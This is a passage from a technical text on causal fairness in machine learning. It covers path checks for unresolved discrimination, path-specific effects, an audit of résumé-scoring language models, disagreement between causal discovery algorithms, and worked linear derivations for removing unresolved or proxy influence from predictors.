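Once we have the graph, we can test R by deleting every resolving variable along with its arrows and checking whether we can get from A to R by following the remaining arrows. If we can, R exhibits unresolved discrimination. We don't have to list the paths, so the test is quick even for a graph with thousands of them.

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an admissions office hides each applicant's sex but still considers hobbies. Sex (A) influences hobbies (X). Hobbies influence the choice of department (E), since chess players may be drawn to mathematics, and the decision (R), since the office gives credit for extracurricular activities. If department choice is resolving, deleting it still leaves the path A → X → R, so the predictor fails the test even though sex is not one of its inputs.

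Capuchin is a system for repairing training data, and its designers come from database research, where the vocabulary is different. They call resolving variables *admissible* and their criterion *justifiable fairness*. In the letters of the 2017 paper, a predictor is justifiably fair if, for every set K of features that includes all the admissible ones,

P(R = r | do(A = a), do(K = k)) = P(R = r | do(A = a′), do(K = k))

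If you set the features in K by intervention and then change A, the distribution of R must stay the same. This holds whenever every directed path from A to R contains an admissible variable. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) observe in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that the criterion typically coincides with the absence of unresolved discrimination.

The requirement covers every such K because a designer could otherwise hide an influence by cancelling it. Suppose there are no admissible variables, X = A + N_X, and R = X − A. If you change A and let X respond, R doesn't change, because it equals N_X. But if you hold X fixed at x, R becomes x − A, which depends on A. The predictor is therefore not justifiably fair, and it also fails the path check because of the arrow A → R.

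This exposes an ambiguity in the 2017 paper. Its definition forbids unblocked paths, but when Kilbertus and colleagues discuss how to remove unresolved discrimination, they require only that R's distribution stay the same when A changes and E does not respond. R = X − A meets this condition. A test of a predictor therefore needs to specify whether it checks for forbidden paths or for a net influence along them.

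Salimi and colleagues advertise that their method needs only the list of admissible variables, not a full graph. A later system by Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), *CausalPre*, also needs only this list, but they state what they assume in place of the graph, including faithfulness.

### Measuring the influence

To measure how much influence gets past the resolving variables, analysts estimate path-specific effects. With a single resolving variable, let E(a) be the value that E would take if we set A to a. Then R(a′, E(a)) is the prediction a person would get if we set A to a′ but kept E at the value it would have had under a. This is a *nested counterfactual*, and it splits the total effect into two parts:

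unresolved effect = average of [R(a′, E(a)) − R(a, E(a))]

resolved effect = average of [R(a′, E(a′)) − R(a′, E(a))]

The unresolved effect is the natural direct effect with E as the mediator. "Direct" is slightly misleading, because the effect includes any influence that bypasses E, such as influence through the mark for a personal statement. In the linear model with α_X = 1, α_E = 2 and β = 1.5, take the predictor R = E + X and raise A by one unit. If E is held fixed, X and therefore R rise by 1, so the unresolved effect is 1. If E is then allowed to change, it rises by 2 and raises X by another 3, so the resolved effect is 5.

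Nobody can observe R(a′, E(a)) when a and a′ differ, because it combines two versions of the same person. Estimating its average takes assumptions, which Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, list for medical treatments:

- **Consistency:** people who already have A = a show us what would happen if we set A to a.
- **No hidden confounding:** once you account for the recorded background variables, nothing else affects both A and E, both A and R, or both E and R.
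- **Overlap:** both groups contain people at every relevant value of E.

If these conditions hold, you can estimate the unresolved effect with the same weighted average as for Berkeley, using predictions instead of admission rates. Overlap was limited in the Berkeley data, since only 25 women applied to department B.

The hobbies example breaks the second assumption even if the office records every hobby. Hobbies affect both department choice and the decision, so you would normally adjust for them. But sex affects hobbies, so adjusting for them would remove part of the influence you are trying to measure. The path check still works on this graph, but you generally can't recover the size of the effect without stronger assumptions.

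If E and R may have a hidden common cause, you can learn very little from outcome data alone. Bhadane and colleagues tested for the arrow A → R at Berkeley using an inequality that Pearl published in 1995. For a given department, the test compares the share of all men who applied there and were admitted with the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected. If the two larger shares add up to more than 1, the arrow must exist. But their sum can't exceed the share of men who applied to that department plus the share of women who did. In the six-department figures, this limit is highest for department C, at 44%, so the test couldn't have detected the arrow even if department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman.

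### An audit of résumé screeners

A program is easier to audit than a committee because the auditor controls all its inputs. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tested models that score job applications, using 60,884 synthetic résumés they generated for five occupations. They took realistic combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, years of experience from a long-running household study, and names from official records. They counted education and experience as job-relevant, and names and addresses as proxies.

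Four language models received the résumés as text. Four vision-language models received them as images, both with and without a photo of the applicant. Each model scored applicants from 0 to 100. Repeating this for each occupation and each protected attribute (sex or race) gave 120 cases. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which were small or dated by 2026, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current screeners.

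Yu and colleagues split the effect of sex or race into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications and an effect through proxies. Qualifications and proxies may influence each other, so the split depends on which you change first. They calculated it in both orders and took the average. They counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and reported five patterns, some of which overlap:

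| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé doesn't show sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving no clear total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through names and addresses only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

An auditor who compared only total effects would have missed the six cases of cancellation. If education and experience are resolving variables, the six cases where the effect runs only through qualifications have no unresolved discrimination, despite the gap in scores. In the 53 mixed cases, an employer could defend only part of the influence.

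Yu and colleagues attribute the 49 direct effects to a model inferring someone's sex from, say, their name and then using it directly, but on a causal graph that influence goes through the name. No direct arrow from sex to the score can exist if the résumé doesn't show sex, and the name, address, education and experience account for everything in it that sex affects. More likely, the estimates miss some of what those variables convey. To get stable estimates, Yu and colleagues had to group the categories of variables that had many, and whatever a model learns from differences within a group may show up as a direct effect. If so, most of the 49 cases may be proxy discrimination, though some of the influence could come from qualifications and be resolved.

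Photos are different because they give the model a route to sex and race that the analysis didn't count among the proxies. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true amount of bias in these models, so they could not check whether their estimates were right. They suggest building models with a known bias and testing whether the method recovers it.

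### When the graph is in doubt

Yu and colleagues knew most of their graph because they had generated the data themselves. Most analysts have to get their graph from experts or from *causal discovery* algorithms, which infer arrows from data. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, using the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome.

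A medical expert helped draw a benchmark graph that linked 27 pairs of variables. The algorithm that came closest, ICA-LiNGAM, found 10 of the 27 links and added 3 that were not in the benchmark. GES found 6 and added 1. The other two, PC and FCI, each found 7 and added 4.

Nagesh and colleagues then estimated path-specific effects, though only for the expert's graph and the FCI graph:

| Effect of sex on death | Expert's graph | FCI graph |
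|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both effects changed sign, but the standard deviations for the expert's graph were above 39%, so neither reversal means much. The largest contributor to the indirect effect, *ejection fraction* (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat), was more stable, falling from 3.59% to 2.41%.

The change in the variables' roles is more informative. In the expert's graph, sex influenced death through variables such as serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function. In the FCI graph, ejection fraction was the only mediator left, and the analysis treated every other variable as a confounder, associated with sex but not affected by it. Suppose a hospital uses creatinine to predict who will die, and nobody has labelled it as resolving. The predictor fails the path check on the expert's graph, but on the FCI graph no path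 runs from sex through creatinine to the predictor. The expert's graph is more believable here, since men tend to have more muscle and therefore higher creatinine. But it isn't the true graph either. It relies on one expert and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which a causal graph is not supposed to have.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, found similar disagreement in a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The PC graph had an arrow from sex to income, along with several indirect paths. The GES graph also had the arrow from sex but no path from race. In the FCI graph, marital status was the only protected attribute with a fully directed path to income. No such path was common to all three graphs.

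One response is to test the predictor on many plausible graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) reruns a discovery algorithm on random resamples of the data, collects all the graphs it finds, and reports how much the result varies between them. On simulated data with three variables, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs, counting repeats, when no background knowledge was used. Adding the rule that nothing can cause the protected attribute reduced this to 109, and the predictions of a simple model varied far less between graphs. Forbidding an arrow from the protected attribute to one of the features weakened the evidence of discrimination but left the confidence intervals narrow, so a mistaken rule could make an auditor confident in a wrong conclusion.

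On the same income dataset, Valério and colleagues identified well-known biases with high confidence. This doesn't necessarily contradict the disagreement that Zanna and colleagues found, because rerunning one algorithm on resampled data shows how much its answer depends on the sample, not how much it depends on the algorithm's assumptions. Anyone who uses this approach should probably run several algorithms as well.

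Another response is to use a less detailed graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses arrows between clusters of variables, which are easier to infer reliably than arrows between individual variables. Such a graph would be enough for the path check as long as no cluster mixed resolving and non-resolving variables.

### Certifying a predictor

If you have to certify that a predictor is free of unresolved discrimination, you can be sure of some of the causal graph. The arrows into R come from the inputs the program reads, and the designer can tell you what those are. You can usually rule out arrows into sex or race, and arrows from later events to earlier ones.

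For the rest, you can draw every arrow that might plausibly exist, in both directions if you are unsure which way it points, and run the path check once. Adding an arrow can create a path from A to R but never remove one, so a predictor that passes on this graph passes on every graph you considered plausible. Hidden common causes don't affect the check, because they don't create directed paths that start at A.

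If the predictor fails, it helps to find out which doubtful arrows are responsible. Whether the hospital's predictor fails might depend on whether sex affects creatinine, which is much easier to settle than whether the whole graph is right. This shortcut doesn't work for effect sizes, because an extra arrow can make an estimate larger or smaller. For effect sizes, it is better to report the range across the plausible graphs.

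Zanna and colleagues distinguish between certifying that an analysis found no path from race to the outcome under a particular specification and certifying that race has no causal influence on the outcome. They propose attaching a *Causal Card* to any finding of no path, to record the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding changes between graphs. They also want auditors to be free to conclude that the evidence is inconclusive. Nobody has yet tested whether these cards change what institutions do.

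Such a certificate would state that no unblocked path runs from sex to the prediction on any of the listed graphs, given the variables labelled as resolving. Many useful predictors will not qualify, because sex and race plausibly affect much of what a dataset records. The only inputs certain to pass are the resolving variables, variables that A affects only through resolving variables, and variables that A clearly doesn't affect.

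## Removing unresolved influence when the predictor cannot see the attribute

A designer can avoid unresolved discrimination by using only features that pass the path check, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the "canonical" approach. This rules out features like the mark for a personal statement, which sex influences partly through department choice and partly by another route. It would be better to keep the mark and remove only the unresolved part of sex's influence. But sometimes the predictor has no access to the protected attribute, because nobody recorded it or a law or policy keeps it out of decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that the designer then generally has to give up some legitimate influence as well, but their algebra, though correct, supports a narrower conclusion.

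### The derivation

Their example adds a predictor to the linear model for E and X, with a weight on each:

E = α_E A + N_E

X = α_X A + βE + N_X

R = λ_E E + λ_X X

The designer chooses only λ_E and λ_X.

To isolate the unresolved influence, Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on E, replacing its equation with a random draw η that has the same distribution as E but is independent of A. At Berkeley, this would mean assigning each applicant the department of another applicant picked at random. Men and women would then apply to the same mix of departments, so any remaining influence of sex on R would not pass through department choice.

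Next, substitute η for E and write out X in full:

R = λ_E η + λ_X (α_X A + βη + N_X)

R = (λ_E + λ_X β) η + λ_X α_X A + λ_X N_X

The distribution of R now has to be the same for every value of A. Since η and N_X are independent of A, only the middle term matters. Changing A from a to a′ shifts everyone's prediction by λ_X α_X (a′ − a), and this is zero only if λ_X α_X is zero. If sex has any direct effect on the mark, α_X is not zero, so the designer must choose

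λ_X = 0

This is the *non-discrimination constraint*, an equation that the predictor's weights must satisfy to remove the forbidden influence. Adjusting λ_E doesn't help, because λ_E multiplies only η. The designer can only drop X and fit R = λ_E E to the training data.

Setting X's weight to zero cuts both the unresolved path A → X → R and the path A → E → X → R, which E resolves. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that, in general, a predictor without access to A can't adjust for unresolved discrimination "without also removing resolved influences". If A were an input with its own weight, the constraint would be λ_A = −λ_X α_X, and the predictor could still use X.

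Proxies are easier to deal with, even though the equations look the same. Put a proxy P where E was, and suppose the aim is to remove the influence of P. Setting P to p gives

R = (λ_P + λ_X β) p + λ_X (α_X A + N_X)

The designer can cancel p by choosing λ_P = −λ_X β, which gives the predictor R = λ_X (X − βP) and still uses X. This works because P is one of the inputs. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, explains the difference in terms of "bundling" paths. A direct weight on P can offset the combined effect of all the paths from P to the predictor through other features, however many there are. Offsetting all of A's influence that does not pass through E would take a direct weight on A, which the predictor cannot see.

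### What the lost path carried

Kilbertus and colleagues don't calculate how much legitimate influence the constraint removes. The calculations that follow extend their example, using a model in which every coefficient is 1 and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

A = 1 or −1, with probability ½ each

E = A + N_E

X = A + E + N_X

Y = E + X + N_Y

The best predictor of Y from E and X is R = E + X. Written in terms of A and the noise, this is 3A + 2N_E + N_X. Each of the three paths from A to R contributes one A, and two of the paths are resolved.

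| | R = E + X | R = E | R = 2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence along A → E → R | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Influence along A → E → X → R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence along A → X → R (unresolved) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on N_E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on N_X | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting X from the predictor leaves R = E, which has only half of the original resolved influence. But the constraint says nothing about λ_E. If the designer raises it from 1 to 2, R = 2E has exactly as much resolved influence as before, though all of it now takes the shorter path. The right weight was already visible in the derivation, where η is multiplied by λ_E + λ_X β. So Kilbertus and colleagues are right that the constraint cuts a legitimate path, but in their own example the predictor doesn't have to lose any legitimate influence. (Simply refitting the predictor without X gives a weight of 2.5 and not 2, because E then also stands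 in for A.)

The designer can't recover N_X, the individual part of the mark, such as how well the applicant writes. N_X doesn't depend on A, and is lost only because it reaches the predictor through the same input as the unresolved influence.

Since E is the only remaining input, everyone who applies to the same department gets the same score. The predictor therefore cannot help a department choose among its own applicants, however accurate it is across the university. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) similarly object that the 2017 approach "unnecessarily" removes information from some of the variables that A affects unfairly. Their method keeps the individual noise terms, but requires the value of A at prediction time.

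Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) also replace a feature in much the same way in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. When a variable depends on both the protected attribute and an acceptable variable, they build an artificial version from the acceptable variable alone and give the predictor that version instead. In the model above, the artificial version of X is E, so E + X becomes 2E.

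Building the replacement first is useful when the outcome isn't a simple sum. In Edström and colleagues' example, the outcome depends on the product of the two variables. If Y depended on X times E, no fixed weight on E could make up for losing X, but a designer could put E in place of X and use E². They point out that the method needs an acceptable variable that influences the one being replaced, since otherwise there is nothing to build the replacement from.

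*LEACE* (2023) describes a method for erasing a concept such as gender from the data a model uses, and includes an example very close to this one. The first feature and the attribute are separate coin tosses, each worth 1 or −1, and the second feature is their sum. Setting the second feature to zero erases the attribute, with an average squared change to the data of 2. Replacing it with a copy of the first feature also erases the attribute, but the average squared change is only 1, because the copy keeps the part of the second feature that came from the first. Similarly, R = 2E keeps the part of X that came from E.

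### When legitimate influence disappears too

Raising the weight on E is possible only if E is an input. Suppose the admissions office removes the department from each file before scoring it. The predictor is then R = λ_X X, and setting λ_X to zero leaves a constant, with no legitimate influence. Educational tests often have this problem, because the resolving variable is ability, which nobody observes directly.

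The criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) treats all influence of A as unfair, so the simplest way to satisfy it is to use only variables that A doesn't affect. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They believed that race and sex had biased both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, so they too had no observed feature they could use. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) also warns that this approach can eliminate most or all of the features. Labelling some variables as resolving reduces the problem only if the dataset contains them.

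Legitimate influence can also disappear when E is an input but its effect on X varies from person to person. Suppose the department shapes some applicants' statements more than others':

X = A + WE + N_X

Here W is 0 for half of the applicants and 2 for the other half, regardless of sex, and nobody records it. The average effect of E on X is still 1, so R = 2E is still the natural replacement for E + X. But E should count three times for applicants with W = 2 and once for those with W = 0, so the replacement has the right amount of resolved influence on average but the wrong amount for every applicant. If W were 1 or −1 with equal chance, the average effect of E on X would be zero. The best replacement would then be R = E, which loses all of sex's influence along A → E → X → R. A predictor that could see A would avoid both problems by using X − A, which still contains WE.

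Seeing A doesn't help if sex itself changes the effect of the department. Suppose readers take the department into account when they mark men's statements, but not when they mark women's:

X = A + E + AE + N_X

With A = 1 for men, a one-unit change in E changes a man's mark by 2 and a woman's by 0. A predictor that reproduced both effects would have to treat the same department differently depending on the applicant's sex, which is the kind of influence the designer is trying to remove. Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can ignore the protected attribute and also reproduce the full effect of an acceptable variable only if the attribute and the variable don't interact. Their theorem is about continuous attributes such as age, but the same reasoning applies to two groups. They call the absence of interaction "a strong assumption" in practice, and where it fails they let the designer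 choose how far to favor one goal over the other.

Dropping a feature removes no legitimate influence if the feature never carried any. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) uses a causal graph to select variables in a simulated example with several hospitals. The protected attribute affects the outcome legitimately through one variable and unfairly through a proxy. The predictor keeps the first variable and drops the proxy. No legitimate path runs through the proxy, so β is effectively zero, and the predictor loses only whatever individual information the proxy contained.

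### Guessing the attribute

If a predictor needs A and doesn't have it, an obvious idea is to estimate A from the inputs it does have. In a linear model, this achieves nothing. Let the guess be Â = aE + bX and give it a weight λ_A:

R = λ_E E + λ_X X + λ_A (aE + bX)

R = (λ_E + λ_A a) E + (λ_X + λ_A b) X

The result is still a weighted sum of E and X. The earlier derivation therefore applies to the new weights, and the total weight on X must be zero.

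In the model with all coefficients equal to 1, the best linear guess of A is Â = X/3. E drops out because E = A + N_E and X − E = A + N_X are equally noisy measurements of A, so the guess weights them equally, and their sum is X. Subtracting this guess from E + X gives E + ⅔X, which keeps two thirds of the unresolved influence. To remove all of it, the designer has to subtract three times the guess, which leaves R = E.

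Nonlinear predictors are less constrained, but they may take strange forms. Suppose the noise terms are normally distributed, and let U = X − E, which equals A + N_X. The quantity U³ − 4U averages zero for both men and women, because U³ averages 4 for men and −4 for women, while U averages 1 and −1. It also correlates positively with N_X. Adding a small multiple of it to 2E would therefore recover some information about how well people write without changing either sex's average score.

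But U³ − 4U falls as U rises from about −1.15 to 1.15, so more than half of the applicants would get a lower score for a slightly better mark. The trick also doesn't fully meet the 2017 requirement, since it equalizes the averages for men and women but not the whole distributions.

### Cancelling with a second feature

Kilbertus and colleagues allow that some choice of weights might satisfy their requirement without setting λ_X to zero, but say there is "no principled way" to construct it. Kusner and colleagues similarly allow that a predictor can use features that A affects if the predictor's overall dependence on A disappears, but say this "will not happen in general".

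It can happen when a second feature carries the same unwanted influence. Suppose every applicant also writes a short paragraph on a set topic, and a reader marks it for style. Sex affects this mark just as it affects X, but the department doesn't affect it:

X₂ = A + N₂

Give X₂ a weight λ₂ and replace E with η as before:

R = (λ_E + λ_X) η + (λ_X + λ₂) A + λ_X N_X + λ₂ N₂

The term in A disappears if λ₂ = −λ_X, so the predictor can use the difference X − X₂, which equals E + N_X − N₂. It keeps the legitimate influence along A → E → X → R and some of the individual information in N_X. It has no net unresolved influence, even though A is not one of its inputs. The 2017 conclusion therefore holds for some graphs but not all, which is how its "in general" has to be read.

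The unresolved influence cancels exactly even if X₂ is a poor measurement of A, but a noisy X₂ makes the difference less useful because each unit of N_X comes with a unit of N₂. A predictor with access to A could compute E + X − A, which equals 2E + N_X. The table gives the weights that come closest to that predictor for different amounts of noise in X₂.

| Variance of N₂ | Share of X₂'s variance due to A | λ_E | λ_X | λ₂ |
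|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ¼ | 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In the top row, X₂ is the protected attribute under another name. An organization that is not allowed to use A would probably have trouble defending that predictor. Further down the table, the predictor relies less and less on X and approaches R = 2E.

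The negative weight on X₂ is also hard to defend to applicants. With the weights in the middle row, someone loses half a point for every extra point on the set paragraph, even if they earned it by writing well. If N₂ and N_X both reflect writing ability, the subtraction also removes some of the information the designer wanted to keep. In the extreme case where N₂ and N_X are identical, X − X₂ is just E. The ideal second feature would share the bias in X but none of its merit, and real datasets probably contain few such features.

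Cancellation works better when the second feature lies on the unresolved path itself. Suppose readers reward self-promotion, men promote themselves more, and a program can count the self-promoting phrases in each statement. Call the count M:

M = A + N_M

X = M + E + N_X

Then X − M = E + N_X, with no added noise, because X contains all of M. This is the 2017 procedure for proxies, with M as the proxy. The designer doesn't need A in the training data, since a regression of X on M and E gives the right amount to subtract. As with any proxy, the predictor loses the noise term N_M. In their own linear example, Chiappa and Gillam call a constraint of this kind "suboptimal" because it discards everything in the variable it cancels.

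Two biased features can make up for a missing resolving variable. Suppose one mathematics question favours boys, another favours girls by the same amount, and both depend equally on ability. Adding the two scores cancels the biases and keeps the effect of ability, even though ability was never an input.

### Finding the weights systematically

For linear models, "no principled way" is too pessimistic. *LEACE* proves that a linear transformation of the features removes all linear information about an attribute exactly when it maps the features' covariances with that attribute to zero. With a two-valued attribute, this means the weights must satisfy one equation. With one feature, its weight must be zero, which is the 2017 result. With ten features, nine independent combinations remain available. Estimating the covariances requires A in the training data, but the predictor doesn't need it afterwards.

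*LEACE* does not distinguish between resolved and unresolved influence, so this recipe has to be applied to the right quantities. In the example with the set paragraph, the designer should first subtract the department's contribution, E, from X and then look for combinations of X − E and X₂. Both have a covariance of 1 with A, so the surviving combination is their difference, (X − E) − X₂. The predictor can use this difference alongside E.

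Suppose the designer skips that step and erases A from E and X directly. Their covariances with A are 1 and 2, so the only combination that survives is 2E − X, which equals N_E − N_X. Fitting this to Y gives it a weight of ½, so the predictor is

R = E − ½X

A better personal statement now lowers the score. With the department held fixed, raising A by one unit lowers R by ½, so unresolved influence remains but in the opposite direction. The total effect of A is zero only because this illegitimate influence is canceled by the legitimate, resolved influence of +½.

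*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies the method so that the features keep their covariance with the outcome. This preserves more useful information when there are many features. It can't help here, because removal leaves only one combination of E and X, and the extra condition can only change its scale.

The claim that there is "no principled way" to remove the influence has more support in nonlinear models. Kilbertus explains that even a predictor with direct access to a proxy can neutralize its influence only if that influence takes a suitable form. The predictor can subtract a term that the proxy adds to the prediction, or divide by a nonzero factor that it contributes. But there is no clear way to remove the influence of a proxy P that acts inside a function like sin(e^(X₁P)), where X₁ is another feature. Using a stand-in such as X₂ makes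 this harder, because its noise passes through the same functions. The designer also has no guarantee that the dataset contains a suitable second feature.

### Why the path check still fails

A predictor that uses X − X₂ has no net unresolved influence, but it fails the path check because two paths, A → X → R and A → X₂ → R, bypass E. It meets the weaker requirement used in the derivation and passes the strictest of three tests that Plečko and Meinshausen define for models with resolving variables. Changing A while holding E fixed leaves every individual's prediction unchanged, not just the average.

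The failed path check still matters because the cancellation depends on sex having equal effects on X and X₂, and the designer controls neither effect. Suppose the university trains its readers, and the effect of sex on the personal statement falls from 1 to 0.2, but the people who mark the set paragraph get no training. With the weights from the middle row of the table, the unresolved influence of A on R goes from zero to 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, so the predictor starts to discriminate against men even though the readers have become fairer.

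The two effects also have to be equal for each person, not just on average. Kusner and colleagues warn that a constraint on averages can be satisfied even when half of the individuals face strong discrimination and the other half receive strong favouritism. Suppose sex has an effect of 2 on the personal statement for half of the applicants and no effect for the rest, while its effect on the set paragraph is always 1. The average effects still match, but with the same weights the unresolved influence is +0.5 for half of the applicants and −0.5 for the others. These cancel out on average, so an auditor who measured only the average would not detect them.

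R = 2E has neither weakness. It cannot help a department decide which of its own applicants to admit, but it stays free of unresolved influence however the readers behave, because it does not depend on their marks.

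## Removing unresolved influence when the predictor can see the attribute

A predictor that can read A doesn't have to drop X, because it can subtract the part of X that came from A. In the linear model, give A a weight of its own:

R = λ_E E + λ_X X + λ_A A

As before, replace E with a random draw η that is independent of A, and write out X in full:

R = (λ_E + λ_X β) η + (λ_X α_X + λ_A) A + λ_X N_X

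R has the same distribution for every value of A if the bracket in front of A is zero. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore arrive at the constraint

λ_A = −λ_X α_X

The designer can still choose λ_E and λ_X freely, and the predictor becomes R = λ_E E + λ_X (X − α_X A).

In the running model, where every coefficient is 1, this turns E + X into R = E + X − A, which equals 2E + N_X.

| | R = E + X | R = E + X − A |
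|---|---|---|
| Influence along A → E → R | 1 | 1 |
| Influence along A → E → X → R | 1 | 1 |
| Influence along A → X → R | 1 | 1 |
| Influence along A → R | 0 | −1 |
| Net unresolved influence | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on N_X | 1 | 1 |

Both resolved paths keep their full strength, and the new arrow A → R cancels the influence along A → X → R. The predictor also still depends on N_X, so unlike R = 2E, it can help a department choose among its own applicants.

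Plečko and Meinshausen extend the constraint to linear models with any number of features. For each feature, they multiply the arrow strengths along each path from A that avoids the resolving variables, add these products, and multiply the sum by the feature's weight. The weight on A must be minus the total over all features. The equation printed in their 2019 paper has the opposite sign on A's weight, which looks like a slip, since it would double the influence instead of cancelling it. The constraint is a single equation however many features there are, so it leaves the designer a lot of freedom.

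### Same mark, different score

Suppose a man (A = 1) and a woman (A = −1) apply to the same department (E = 0), and each gets a mark of 1 for the personal statement (X = 1). Under R = E + X − A, he scores 0 and she scores 2, which looks like plain discrimination against men.

But X = A + E + N_X, so his mark is made up of 1 point from the readers' preference for the way men write and 0 from N_X, while hers is made up of −1 from that preference and 2 from N_X. She wrote the better statement but got the same mark because of the readers' preference. The subtraction removes a difference that was already in X before the predictor used it. A man and a woman applying to this department with the same N_X get the same score, whereas under R = E + X the man would score two points more.

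This answer is justified only if the decision to call X non-resolving is. Suppose men's statements get higher marks because schools taught boys to write better than girls. The algebra would be the same, but the subtraction would then compensate women for a real disadvantage, which some people would defend and others wouldn't.

Using the protected attribute may also be illegal, even if the predictor has no net unresolved influence. As Plečko and Bareinboim summarize it, the doctrine of *disparate treatment* prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision at all. The US statute that codified business necessity in 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests by race or sex.

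Like any predictor that relies on cancellation, R = E + X − A fails the path check, and its weight on A becomes wrong if the readers' preference changes. A designer who records A can at least notice the change and re-estimate α_X.

### The mirror image for proxies

Now suppose the readers see each applicant's first name, and the name affects the mark. Let P be the name, coded as a number, and let it take the place of E in the graph:

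X = α_X A + βP + N_X

As before, Kilbertus and colleagues cancel the influence of P by setting λ_P = −λ_X β, which gives

R = λ_X (X − βP)

The two procedures look alike but keep opposite parts of X:

| | Resolving variable E | Proxy P |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden influence | A's, unless it passes through E | P's |
| Intervention | Replace E with a random draw, then change A | Set P to p |
| Weight that cancels it | λ_A = −λ_X α_X | λ_P = −λ_X β |
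| What is left of X | X − α_X A = βE + N_X | X − βP = α_X A + N_X |

When E is a resolving variable, the predictor removes the direct influence of A on the mark and keeps the influence that passes through E. When the name is a proxy, the predictor instead removes the influence that passes through the name. It keeps the direct influence of sex on the mark, which is allowed under the benevolent viewpoint.

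To remove the forbidden influence in either problem, the predictor needs a direct weight on the variable where that influence starts. The proxy P is already an input, so the two problems no longer differ in this respect once A is also an input.

Deleting the name from the predictor's inputs would be enough if the name affected none of the other features, as Kilbertus and colleagues prove. This would hold if the readers marked anonymous statements. But if they saw the names, the name has already influenced X, and the predictor needs the name as an input to remove that influence.

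The objection that people with equal marks get unequal scores applies here too. Kilbertus and colleagues define a stricter condition, *no individual proxy discrimination*, which requires R to have the same distribution for every name among people with the same X. The predictor λ_X (X − βP) fails this condition because it gives different scores to two people with the same mark but different names. They point out that such people may also differ in unrecorded ways, and the correction assumes that they do.

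### Why the coefficient has to be causal

The designer has to estimate β or α_X from data, and an ordinary regression can give the wrong number. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish E[X | do(P)], the average mark if someone sets the name from outside, from E[X | P], the average mark among people who have that name. They prove that if P adds a fixed multiple of itself to X, any predictor based on X − E[X | do(P)] is free of proxy discrimination. They warn that this isn't generally true of predictors based on X − E[X | P], the result of the natural approach of "regressing out" P.

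Suppose that P = A + N_P and X = A + P + N_X, with A equal to 1 or −1 and noise variances of 1. The name's causal effect on the mark is 1. But a regression of X on P gives a coefficient of 1.5, because people with typically male names are usually men, and the readers also prefer the way men write. Using this coefficient, the designer would compute

X − 1.5P = A − 0.5P + N_X

and a more masculine name would now lower the score. The two averages coincide only if one of the arrows A → P and A → X is missing. If the training data include A, regressing X on both P and A gives the correct value of 1. Otherwise the designer needs some other source of evidence, such as an experiment that changes the names.

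The coefficient α_X is easy to estimate wrongly. In the running model, regressing X on A alone gives 2, because that coefficient includes the influence that passes through the department. Subtracting 2A produces R = E + X − 2A = 2E − A + N_X, which discriminates against men. Regressing X on both A and E gives the correct value for A's coefficient, 1.

Even that fails if something unrecorded affects both the department and the mark. Let H be the quality of an applicant's earlier schooling, again with a variance of 1:

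E = A + H + N_E

X = A + E + H + N_X

Among applicants with the same E, the men now tend to have lower H, since being male already raised their E. Their weaker schooling offsets part of the readers' preference for them, so the regression gives A a coefficient of ½. Subtracting ½A leaves half of the unresolved influence in place. Kruskal raised this problem about Berkeley, and it affects removing the influence as much as detecting it.

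### Adjusting ranks instead of subtracting

Subtraction works if A shifts everybody's mark by the same amount. For other cases, Plečko and Meinshausen wrote a software package called *fairadapt*, which changes the data instead of the predictor's weights:

1. Choose a baseline group, such as men, and set A to that group's value for everyone.
2. Leave the resolving variables as they are.
3. Take the other variables that A affects, one at a time, with causes before effects. For each person, find their rank among people with the same direct causes. A woman's mark might be at the 75th percentile for women who applied to her department.
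4. Replace her value with the one at the same rank among people who have her adjusted causes, here the 75th percentile for men who applied to that department.
5. Adjust the outcomes in the training data in the same way, train a predictor on the adjusted data, and adjust each new applicant's features before scoring them.

The package estimates the ranks with quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees to predict percentiles as well as averages. In the running model, adjusting to the male baseline adds 2 to every woman's mark and leaves men's marks unchanged. This is the same as using X − A + 1, so the result differs from that of the linear constraint only by a constant.

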